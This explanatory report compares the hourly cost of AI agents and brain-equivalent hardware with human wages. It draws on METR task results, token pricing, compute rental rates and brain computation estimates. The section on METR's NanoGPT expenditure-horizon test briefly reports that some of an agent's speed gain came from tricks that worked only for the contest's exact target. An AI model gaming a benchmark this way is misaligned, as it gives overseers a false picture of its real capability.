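# The hourly cost of AI and brain-equivalent hardware compared with human wages

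## How an hour of machine work is priced against a wage

The hourly cost of AI is what it costs to run an AI system, or the chips it runs on, either for an hour or for as long as it takes to do what a person does in an hour. Engineers, forecasters and economists have long compared this cost with wages, because employers have a reason to replace a worker with a machine that does the same work for less. Some price brain-equivalent hardware, which matches an estimate of the brain's capacity on some measure, while others price the AI systems that firms already use. Their estimates range from fractions of a cent to hundreds of dollars an hour, and much of the spread arises because they price different things.

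Suppose a software bug would take an engineer one hour to fix, and the engineer costs the employer $120 an hour. An AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, works on the same bug for 15 minutes and costs $5. The agent therefore costs $20 an hour to run, but if its fix works, the employer has paid $5 for what would have been an hour of engineering. If the fix fails, the employer still has the bug and has lost $5 plus the time it took someone to discover the failure.

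### Two kinds of hour

The $20 in this example is the price of a clock hour, which is one hour of a machine or model running, however much work it does. The $5 is the price of a human-equivalent hour, which is the amount of work a competent person does in one hour, however long the machine takes to do it. The cost of a human-equivalent hour is the cost of a clock hour divided by the number of human hours of work the machine completes in it, here four.

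Many disagreements about the cost of AI start when someone skips that division. A person who rents a chip for $3 an hour and concludes that AI labour costs $3 an hour has assumed that one chip does one person's work. But a large model may need many chips, and those chips may serve many users at once.

METR, a research organisation, tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length in human time, so a two-hour task is one that takes a human expert two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, but METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average but were new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would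 often finish sooner, so a task that METR lists as one hour may take an established employee much less time.

### The wage

US private employers paid an average of $46.89 for each hour worked in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Of that, $32.82 was wages and salaries and $14.07 was benefits, including paid leave and legally required contributions such as payroll taxes. This total is called the loaded wage. For full-time private workers, it was $54.00.

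People most often price AI agents against software engineers, who cost more. An engineer on $130,000 a year, near the US median for the job, earns $62.50 an hour over 2,080 paid hours. If benefits make up 31.5% of total compensation, as they do for full-time private workers generally, the loaded wage is about $91 an hour. On a salary of $200,000, it is about $140. Both loaded figures are probably a little high, since some benefits don't grow with salary.

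Estimates use anything from $50 to $150 an hour for human labor. The low end is roughly an average full-time worker, and the high end is a senior engineer. Some estimates count only wages, while others add benefits and other employment costs. The choice of hourly rate can change the cost ratio, which is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it, by a factor of three even if the AI stays the same.

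### Owning and renting the hardware

For someone who owns the machine, the cost of a clock hour is the purchase price spread over the hours of use:

cost per hour = purchase price ÷ (years of life × 8,760 × share of time in use) + power

Suppose an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models run on, costs $40,000 and lasts four years. That price is in the middle of the $30,000 to $50,000 estimate that IntuitionLabs cites for Nvidia's B200. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the chip is always busy, it costs about $1.14 an hour before power. If it is busy half the time, each useful hour costs $2.28. Electricity adds much less: 10 cents an hour for a chip that draws one kilowatt at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

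However, a chip can't run without a server, a network, cooling and a building. IntuitionLabs also cites an estimate that a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips costs about $5.7 million to buy and install, and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. The estimate puts the cost at $2.60 to $2.90 for each hour that a chip is in use, with the rack busy 80% to 90% of the time. The formula gives the same hourly cost range if the rack lasts five years and running costs fall in the middle of their range. So even with little idle time, the full cost of a clock hour is more than twice what the price of the chip alone suggests.

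Renters pay the market price of compute, which is computing capacity used over time. That price covers the owner's costs when supply is ample and can go far above them when chips are scarce. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) put the median advertised rate in November 2026 at $5.45 an hour for the newest chips, $1.60 for the generation of Nvidia's H100, and $1.06 for older ones. Rates vary as much by supplier as by chip. In September, IntuitionLabs found the big three cloud companies asking between $6.88 and $14.24 per chip-hour, while some specialist firms offered an H100 from $1.99. Advertised rates also overstate what customers pay. In mid-October, actual H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour, compared with a median advertised rate of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

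Chip rents don't reliably fall. Sarı's median for the newest group was $2.12 in October 2024, and it has more than doubled in two years, though the mix of listings changed over that time. The trend may be reversing. On 30 November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. We can't infer much from these changes about the cost of a human-equivalent hour, because a newer chip at a higher rent may do several times the work.

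### Paying by the token

Many firms that use AI never rent a chip. They pay by the token, the unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, in which companies run language models and bill for them. The bill is:

cost = output tokens × output price + input tokens × input price

Input is everything the model reads, and output is everything it writes, including its intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's strongest public model costs the same, according to ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). OpenAI also sells smaller models for much less. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50.

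A fairly quick writer might finish 1,000 words in an hour, or about 1,333 tokens. At $40 per million tokens, that text costs 5 cents. The average private-sector loaded wage for the hour is nearly 900 times as much. Someone who typed without a pause at 40 words a minute would produce only 13 cents' worth.

Most of the cost of an agent's hour comes from rereading its own work. At 50 tokens a second, the agent emits 180,000 tokens, which cost $7.20 at the same price. But a language model keeps no memory between steps, so at each step the agent's software sends the whole record of the work so far back in as input. If each step emits 500 tokens, it takes ten seconds, and there are 360 steps in the hour. If the record starts at 10,000 tokens and grows to 190,000, it averages 100,000, and the model reads 36 million tokens over the hour. At $8 per million, the reading costs $288.

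Almost nobody pays that, because providers steeply discount text that the model has just processed and they have kept in a cache. At Anthropic's price of 20 cents per million tokens for cache reads, the reading costs $7.20 and the total is $14.40.

| Model | One hour of a person's writing | One clock hour of the agent, with cache | One clock hour of the agent, no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.05 | $14.40 | $295 |
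| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.05 | $21.60 | $295 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.01 | $5.40 | $74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0007 | $0.45 | $3.69 |

These totals leave out the fee for adding new text to the cache. At OpenAI's rate of $12.50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, caching the agent's own output would add $2.25.

The writer's hour looks almost free because its price covers only the finished text. A person who writes 1,000 words in an hour also reads, thinks, deletes and looks things up, and the wage covers all of it. The agent's bill includes the tokens it uses for the equivalent of those activities. The bill is also for a clock hour, in which the agent produces 135 times as many words as the writer. If the agent gets through four hours of a person's work in that time, the $14.40 comes to $3.60 per human-equivalent hour, but if it makes no progress, the money is wasted.

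Oz notes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill grows with the square of the session's length, since each new step rereads all the earlier ones. If the same agent runs for two hours instead of one, the cached reading costs about $27 instead of $7. Some price lists also charge higher rates for long prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doubles the input and cache rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, a size this agent would reach in its second hour. Developers therefore have the agent summarise its record and start again from the summary.

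Differences in speed make an hourly price even harder to interpret. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price per token. An hour of output in this mode costs up to five times as much, but a given piece of work costs only twice as much and is finished sooner.

### How fast token prices have fallen

Using three years of results on six standard tests, the research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching the best models' scores fell. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Depending on the test and the score, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure they would continue. The data ends in March 2025, going by the dates in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

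Using more tokens can cancel out a lower price per token, so a better measure is the expected cost of one correct answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from using costlier models. They also cite work by Erol on this measure, called "cost-of-pass", which fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024 exam. The large gap suggests that hard work gets cheaper more slowly, but two tests are thin evidence.

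All these figures are for a fixed level of ability. A firm that always buys the current model in a given price class saves much less. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices took 1.10 years to halve among economy models and 1.55 years among mid-range ones, or falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. In the top price class, Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than its predecessor. Anyone who applies a 40-fold yearly fall to the cost of AI labour is assuming that last year's model is good enough for the job.

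### Failure and checking

According to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. Brockman had an interest in selling an expensive model, but he is right, because the price of a completed task includes the failed attempts and the checking.

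Suppose an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p. One success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is (c + v)/p. In the bug example, an attempt costs $5, and an engineer paid $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking it, which costs $20. If half of all attempts work, fixing the bug costs $50 on average, ten times the token cost of a single attempt.

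An employer might prefer to let the agent try once and have the engineer redo the failures. That costs $25 for every bug plus $120 for half of them, or $85 on average, which is still less than the $120 for going straight to the engineer. In general, AI saves money under either policy when p is greater than (c + v) divided by the cost of the human work, here about 21%. Cheaper tokens would barely help, because even if the attempt were free, the average would only fall from $85 to $80.

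The $50 figure is correct only if the check catches every failure and attempts are independent, so that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's results for GPT-5 contradict the assumption of independence. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task the agent always fails only adds to the bill. Suppose the bugs divide the same way and the agent fixes those in the mixed third half the time. Two tries before handing over to the engineer would then cost $87.50 on average, slightly more than handing over after one failed try. If attempts were independent, two tries would cost $67.50.

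Missed failures can add more to the cost. Suppose that, under the one-try policy, the check misses one bad fix in five, and each miss later causes $500 of trouble. The engineer redoes fewer bugs, which saves an average of $12 per bug, but the missed fixes add $50. The average cost rises from $85 to $123, more than it would have cost to give the engineer the bug in the first place.

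## What hardware as powerful as the brain would cost per hour

Long before there were AI agents to time, engineers tried to work out when a machine could match a person for the same money. They had no working system to measure, so they priced hardware. They estimated the brain's capacity, multiplied it by the price of that much capacity for an hour, and compared the result with a wage. If the machine still cost too much, they extrapolated falling prices to the date when it wouldn't:

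cost per hour = brain's capacity × price of one unit of capacity for an hour

years to wait = years per tenfold price fall × log₁₀(cost per hour ÷ wage)

Suppose brain-equivalent hardware costs $100,000 an hour, a worker costs $100 an hour, and hardware prices fall tenfold every four years. The hardware costs 1,000 times as much as the worker, so its price has to fall tenfold three times to match the wage, which takes 12 years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves that date by only four years. An error in the rate of price decline matters more, because if prices fall half as fast, the wait doubles to 24 years.

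This method gives the cost of running the hardware for an hour. That equals the cost of a human-equivalent hour only if the hardware runs software that does a person's work at a person's speed.

### Estimates of the brain in FLOPS

Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He scaled up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

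This estimate assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina. An earlier estimate by Moravec, which scaled by the number of neurons instead, was a tenth as large, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Moravec also checked the figure against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS machine, which has a thirtieth of the power estimated for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but the check is weak because Moravec had no separate evidence for that share.

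Other estimates are much higher. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* gives 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates that it would take 10¹⁸ FLOPS to simulate the firing of a brain's neurons, 10²² to include their electrical behaviour in more detail, and 10²⁵ to include their chemistry.

Much of the gap arises because Moravec's 1998 figure is for efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons without copying each cell. It allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a calculator multiplying them.

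Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the signals passing through the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes (brief electrical pulses) a second. If replicating the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 operations, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. The 2023 essay argues for the low end of Carlsmith's inputs and concludes that 10¹⁴ is more than enough, given the right algorithm.

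In April 2015, AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, converted the older estimates of the brain's computing power into hourly hardware prices (Grace 2015). It put the price of hardware at $10⁻¹³ per hour for each FLOPS. Moravec's estimate, made in instructions per second, converts to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, so hardware that matched it cost $3 an hour. Hardware that matched Kurzweil's estimate cost $1,000 an hour, and the hourly prices for Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates were $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion.

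Grace assumed that prices fell tenfold every four years and calculated when hardware as powerful as the brain would cost the same as a $100-an-hour worker. On Moravec's estimate, this happened in about 2009. On Kurzweil's, it would happen in about 2019, and on Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates, in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) later gave a range from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. It used the same hardware price at both ends, so the whole spread comes from the estimate of the brain's computing power, which runs from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOPS. The hardware price was also uncertain. Two years later, AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* found prices 10 to 100 times lower than the 2015 estimate and attributed most of the difference to error rather than progress. Even a hundredfold error is small compared with the range, whose top is more than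 300 billion times its bottom.

### What counts as affordable

Moravec and Grace also disagreed about how cheap the machine has to be. Moravec expected human-like machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, a price he forecast for the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person when scientists needed it for simulations that no person could do.

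Grace argued that people would build a machine as powerful as the brain by the time it cost $1 million. If the machine runs continuously for three years and does work worth $50 an hour, it earns about $1.3 million. A $1,000 machine that worked only 40 hours a week over the same period would cost 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that, so there's no reason to wait for the price to fall that far. At Grace's rate of price decline, using the $1,000 threshold instead of the $1 million one makes the date 12 years later.

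Grace's threshold makes more sense, although it assumes the machine runs around the clock. At 40 hours a week, the machine would earn only about $310,000. Moravec was describing a scarce machine with better uses, but that matters less when firms rent capacity by the hour, because the rent already reflects what other users would pay. An employer can therefore compare the rent with the wage.

### Counting signals instead of calculations

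FLOPS measure only arithmetic, but a computer also has to store information and move it around. Carlsmith gives the example of a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have enough memory to store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths and so had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

AI Impacts therefore also priced the brain in TEPS, which measure how fast a computer moves information around a large network. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, communication takes up a growing share of the work as computers get larger, and the brain spends at least a tenth of its energy on it. The brain's communication is also easier to estimate than its computation, because researchers can count spikes but don't know what in the brain corresponds to one operation.

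Computers earn their TEPS scores on Graph500, a benchmark that times a search through a huge random network. A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is a network too, so AI Impacts counted one traversed edge each time a spike reaches a synapse:

1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes a second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The brain's performance is estimated at 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). In 2015, a billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour, including energy, so brain-equivalent hardware would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The top of the range is 36 times the bottom, mainly because estimates of the firing rate differ by a factor of 20.

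The result depends on several assumptions. AI Impacts left out communication inside neurons, and including it would raise the total. It assumed that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the benchmark, and one of its researchers expected this to be wrong by less than a factor of two. It also assumed that busy neurons don't have unusually many or few synapses. Each point in a benchmark network has about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand, but AI Impacts expected this to make little difference because search time depends mostly on the total number of links.

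The largest assumption is that communication is what limits the brain, and would also limit a computer doing the same work. If this is wrong, the TEPS price is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a person.

AI Impacts guessed that TEPS prices, like FLOPS prices, fell tenfold every four years. At that rate, brain-equivalent hardware would cost $100 an hour sometime between about 2022 and 2028.

NVIDIA reported 410 trillion TEPS from a system with 8,192 of its H100 chips, which put it first on Graph 500's November 2025 list. The previous leader, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, had reached about 204 trillion, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025). Both scores fall well inside AI Impacts' range for the brain, so computers with that capacity already exist.

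The hourly prices below are this report's own calculation, not NVIDIA's or AI Impacts'. Each H100 in the record run contributed about 50 billion TEPS. At $2.74 an hour, the price of actual H100 rentals in October 2026, a billion TEPS cost about 5.5 cents an hour. Matching the low estimate of the brain's TEPS would take about 360 chips and cost about $1,000 an hour, and matching the high estimate would take about 12,800 chips and cost about $35,000. At the $5.97 an hour that Amazon charged for reserved blocks of H100s, according to IntuitionLabs, the range is $2,100 to $76,000.

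So hardware at the low end of the range did not reach the forecast price by 2022, and it still costs at least ten times that much. The price of TEPS has fallen about fivefold in eleven years, while the forecast required more than a 500-fold fall. Rent includes the owner's profit and the cost of a building, which the 2015 figure may leave out, but even if these double the price, the underlying fall is only about tenfold. The cost of Fugaku also suggests that prices have fallen much less than forecast. Carlsmith puts it at about $1 billion, including development. Spread over five years, that is 11 cents an hour for a billion TEPS, before electricity.

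### The 2017 timeline

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) tried to turn all this into probabilities. It asked when hardware would perform as many computations as a brain at no greater cost than a person:

T = log(H/C) ÷ log(R)

T is the number of years to wait, H is the FLOPS per dollar needed to match a person, C is the FLOPS that a dollar bought in 2017, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. To find H, AI Impacts assumed that a person earns $100 an hour. At that hourly rate, a machine that runs non-stop for three years would cost $2.6 million. AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and dividing by $2.6 million gives an H of 4 billion to 130 billion FLOPS per dollar. C was 0.3 billion to 30 billion.

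In the best case, hardware in 2017 was already 7.5 times better than it needed to be. In the worst case, it had to improve 433-fold. At 16% a year, the slowest growth AI Impacts considered, T runs from −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means that hardware passed the brain before 2017. At the fastest rate, 78% a year, even the 433-fold improvement would take about 11 years.

AI Impacts then replaced the end points with probability distributions and tried a much wider set of brain estimates. Though not confident in the figures, it settled on a 30% chance that hardware had already matched the brain at the cost of human labor, a 45% chance that it would do so between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would do so later.

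The timeline's main estimate of the brain's FLOPS is converted from an estimate in TEPS. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS. AI Impacts assumed that the brain has the same ratio but had not investigated whether it does. Because of this conversion, any error in the synapse count or firing rate also affects the timeline, so the FLOPS and TEPS calculations are not independent checks on each other.

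### The FLOPS estimates at 2026 prices

An H100's rated peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOPS with 16-bit numbers and about 6.7 × 10¹³, or 15 times less, with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. AI Impacts' 2017 prices were for 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but developers now mostly run AI models at 16 bits or fewer. The table reprices the hardware for each brain estimate at both 16 and 32 bits, using $2.74 per chip-hour.

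| Brain estimate | FLOPS | Grace's price, 2015 | 2026, 16-bit | 2026, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $0.08 | $1.20 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | – | $2.74 | $41 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $27 | $410 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing only | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $2,700 | $41,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | $27 million | $410 million |
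| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $27 billion | $410 billion |

On Carlsmith's central figure, a clock hour of brain-equivalent hardware now costs less than the average US private-sector loaded wage of $46.89, even at 32-bit precision. These prices are low estimates because they assume the chip always runs at its rated peak. AI Impacts thought such ratings could be up to ten times too high.

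It isn't clear which column is right, because nobody knows how precise the brain's signalling is. Since 2015, the price has fallen about 36-fold if 16-bit arithmetic is good enough, but only about 2.4-fold if 32-bit is needed. Both figures are rough, because Grace's price was for owning hardware, not renting it.

Either way, prices fell more slowly than Grace assumed. In 2017, AI Impacts found that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, the type of chip that now runs most AI. Their FLOPS per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or tenfold in about eight. At that rate, the hardware for Sandberg and Bostrom's cheapest brain would cost $100 an hour in about 2039 instead of 2027, and the hardware for their most expensive one would do so in about 2095 instead of 2055.

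Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that $1 million would buy enough hardware for the 10¹⁸ FLOPS brain by 2019 on the trend for supercomputers, or by 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was much too early, since renting that much capacity for three years would cost about $72 million in 2026, even at 16-bit precision.

It is harder to judge whether hardware has passed the $100 mark under AI Impacts' 2017 range, because the brain it assumed costs $25 to $920 an hour at 16 bits. At 32 bits the range is $370 to $14,000, and in TEPS it was $1,000 to $35,000. All three ranges start from the same count of synapses and spikes. They differ because chip designers have cut the cost of low-precision arithmetic much faster than the cost of communication. The H100s in the Graph500 run reached about 0.05 billion TEPS for every trillion 16-bit FLOPS, far below the 1.9 billion in AI Impacts'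 conversion.

### Hardware without software

A firm that rented this hardware would still need the right software, which Carlsmith stresses may be very hard to create. He adds that Moravec and Kurzweil knew this too. Developers now make AI software mostly by training it, which takes far more computing than running the result. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

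Training adds less to the hourly cost than you would expect from those numbers, because developers can copy a trained system onto any number of machines. In 1998, Moravec expected supercomputers at the factory to train programs for robots, which would then start work fully educated. But if nobody can afford the training, or knows what to train, hardware can be cheap for years without replacing any workers.

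AI Impacts accepts that hardware alone isn't enough for AI to match people. It calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does, so human-level hardware running human-level software would do a person's work at a person's cost. Better software could partly make up for weaker hardware, and vice versa, so AI that matches people could arrive before or after human-level hardware. AI Impacts still considers the date of human-level hardware informative, because if hardware matters much more than software, the AI and the hardware should arrive at about the same time.

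Grace noted that if hardware had clearly passed the brain and nothing had happened, that prediction would have failed, and hardware could not be all that matters. On Moravec's estimate, the hardware became cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour in about 2009, but no machine was ready to take that worker's job. The brain may need far more than Moravec's 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, though, so we can't tell from this whether his estimate was too low or the software was missing.

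AI Impacts' definition of software is also hard to apply in practice. Nobody can tell whether a program uses hardware as efficiently as the brain until it does a person's work, and by then an employer can see what the program costs to run.

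## What AI costs on real tasks and in firms

AI agents already do some of the work that people are paid for, so researchers can price the work instead of the hardware. Much of the evidence comes from METR's tests, which record how long an expert needs for each task and how many tokens an agent uses on it. Two analysts have used METR's results to study whether AI labour gets more expensive as agents improve, and reached opposite conclusions.

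### The cost at an agent's limit

METR's main measure of an AI agent is its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what agents cost per hour at that horizon. He divides the budget an agent needs per task to reach a given horizon by the horizon itself, so an agent that needs $10 a task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $5 an hour. Because the horizon is measured in human time, the result is meant as the price of a human-equivalent hour.

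Ord couldn't take the budgets from METR's total spending on its tests, because METR runs agents until they stop improving and sometimes long after that. He instead used a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grows with its budget. At first each extra dollar adds more to the horizon than the last, then it adds less, and eventually it adds almost nothing.

At their cheapest points, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their abilities. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5 went from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 failed half the time and cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer.

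Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, the first agents able to do a week's work will cost too much to use until prices fall. But the pattern depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose costs METR had only estimated, using the prices of o1, an older and unusually expensive OpenAI model. Ord was puzzled by how high these estimates were and thought the true costs might be several times lower.

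In 2026 a critic of Ord examined successful runs in METR's data, on tasks close to each agent's horizon. For the best recent models, these runs typically cost about 3% as much as human work, and that ratio had not risen as agents improved. The critic also tested a spending cap of 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 for a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. Under this cap, the length of task that agents had a 50% chance of finishing still doubled about every three months, roughly as fast as without a cap.

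GPT-5's results show why the two methods disagree. Its median cost was $1.29 when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, but by Ord's method, it needs a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon in that range. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task raises even a two-hour horizon. Above $10 a task, most of GPT-5's gains came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides a budget big enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours. The budget is also a maximum, and most runs on shorter tasks cost far less.

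The critic calculated that this method overstates the typical cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, and an error that varies so much could easily create or hide a trend. The critic's method better estimates the cost of a typical successful run, and its results show no sign that hourly costs are rising.

The 3% figure leaves out failed attempts and checking, so it understates what an employer would pay for finished work. Including the failures changed the ratio little for most models but raised it for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive. The tasks the agent completed may also be the cheapest of their length, so the others could cost more even if the agent could do them.

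Checking the AI's work adds more to the cost. At 3% of the human cost, one attempt at an hour's work costs $3.60. If half of the attempts succeed and an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, each success costs about $47, or 39% of the human cost. That is still much cheaper than a human, but it is 13 times the critic's figure.

### When people become the better buy

Most of METR's tasks have a clear end, but a lot of engineering doesn't. A team can always spend more to make a program a little faster. In July 2026, METR proposed another measure for such work, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more than the person, and above it less. The measure only works if an agent runs out of useful ideas sooner than people do, which METR thinks is true of current agents.

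METR estimated the cost of the human labor behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR that six of their improvements, which added up to 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind other improvements, and settled on about 16 hours for a 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

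METR then gave six agents the record-holding program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 improving it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made the program about 1.5% faster, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain. Some of the remaining gain came from tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target.

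Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents needed chips to test their ideas. Comparing token prices with wages would miss this cost. METR thought its set-up was wasteful because it gave each agent 32 chips throughout, but doubted that a cheaper one would change the horizons much. The two human contributors needed far less hardware, and had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

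METR is least sure about the cost of the human work. The $2,500 leaves out most of the time people spent thinking about the problem in general, as well as the published research they drew on. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of such background work over a year. METR recalculated the horizons for its two strongest agents with other figures:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
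|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost four times what METR assumed, the agents remain more cost-effective for about four times as long, but if people cost less than METR assumed, the agents are barely worth starting. The test also covers only one contest, in which earlier agents had already found some of the easy gains. It did not measure the performance of an engineer working with an agent, who might do better than either alone.

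Even with the right figures, an employer should switch from the agent to a person before the horizon, as soon as the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. By the horizon, the agent has only matched what people would have achieved for the same money, and the last few hundred dollars spent on it have achieved very little.

### What firms spend

By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That increase is consistent with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users spent as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*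 (2026).

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a junior AI researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median AI bill rose from about half that amount to twice that amount in two months. But the AI bills are based on list prices. OpenAI runs its own models and, as The Rundown AI points out, hasn't disclosed what they cost to run.

OpenAI calculated that in August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Several agents often run at once.

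The August figures also imply a minimum price per clock hour. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940 a day, or about $38 per agent-hour. That is more than the earlier token calculation's figure of about $20 for an hour of steady work by one agent, though a research agent may use tokens very differently.

The $38 isn't the price of a human-equivalent hour, because OpenAI's running times don't measure how much useful work the agents did. People also did part of the work, and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

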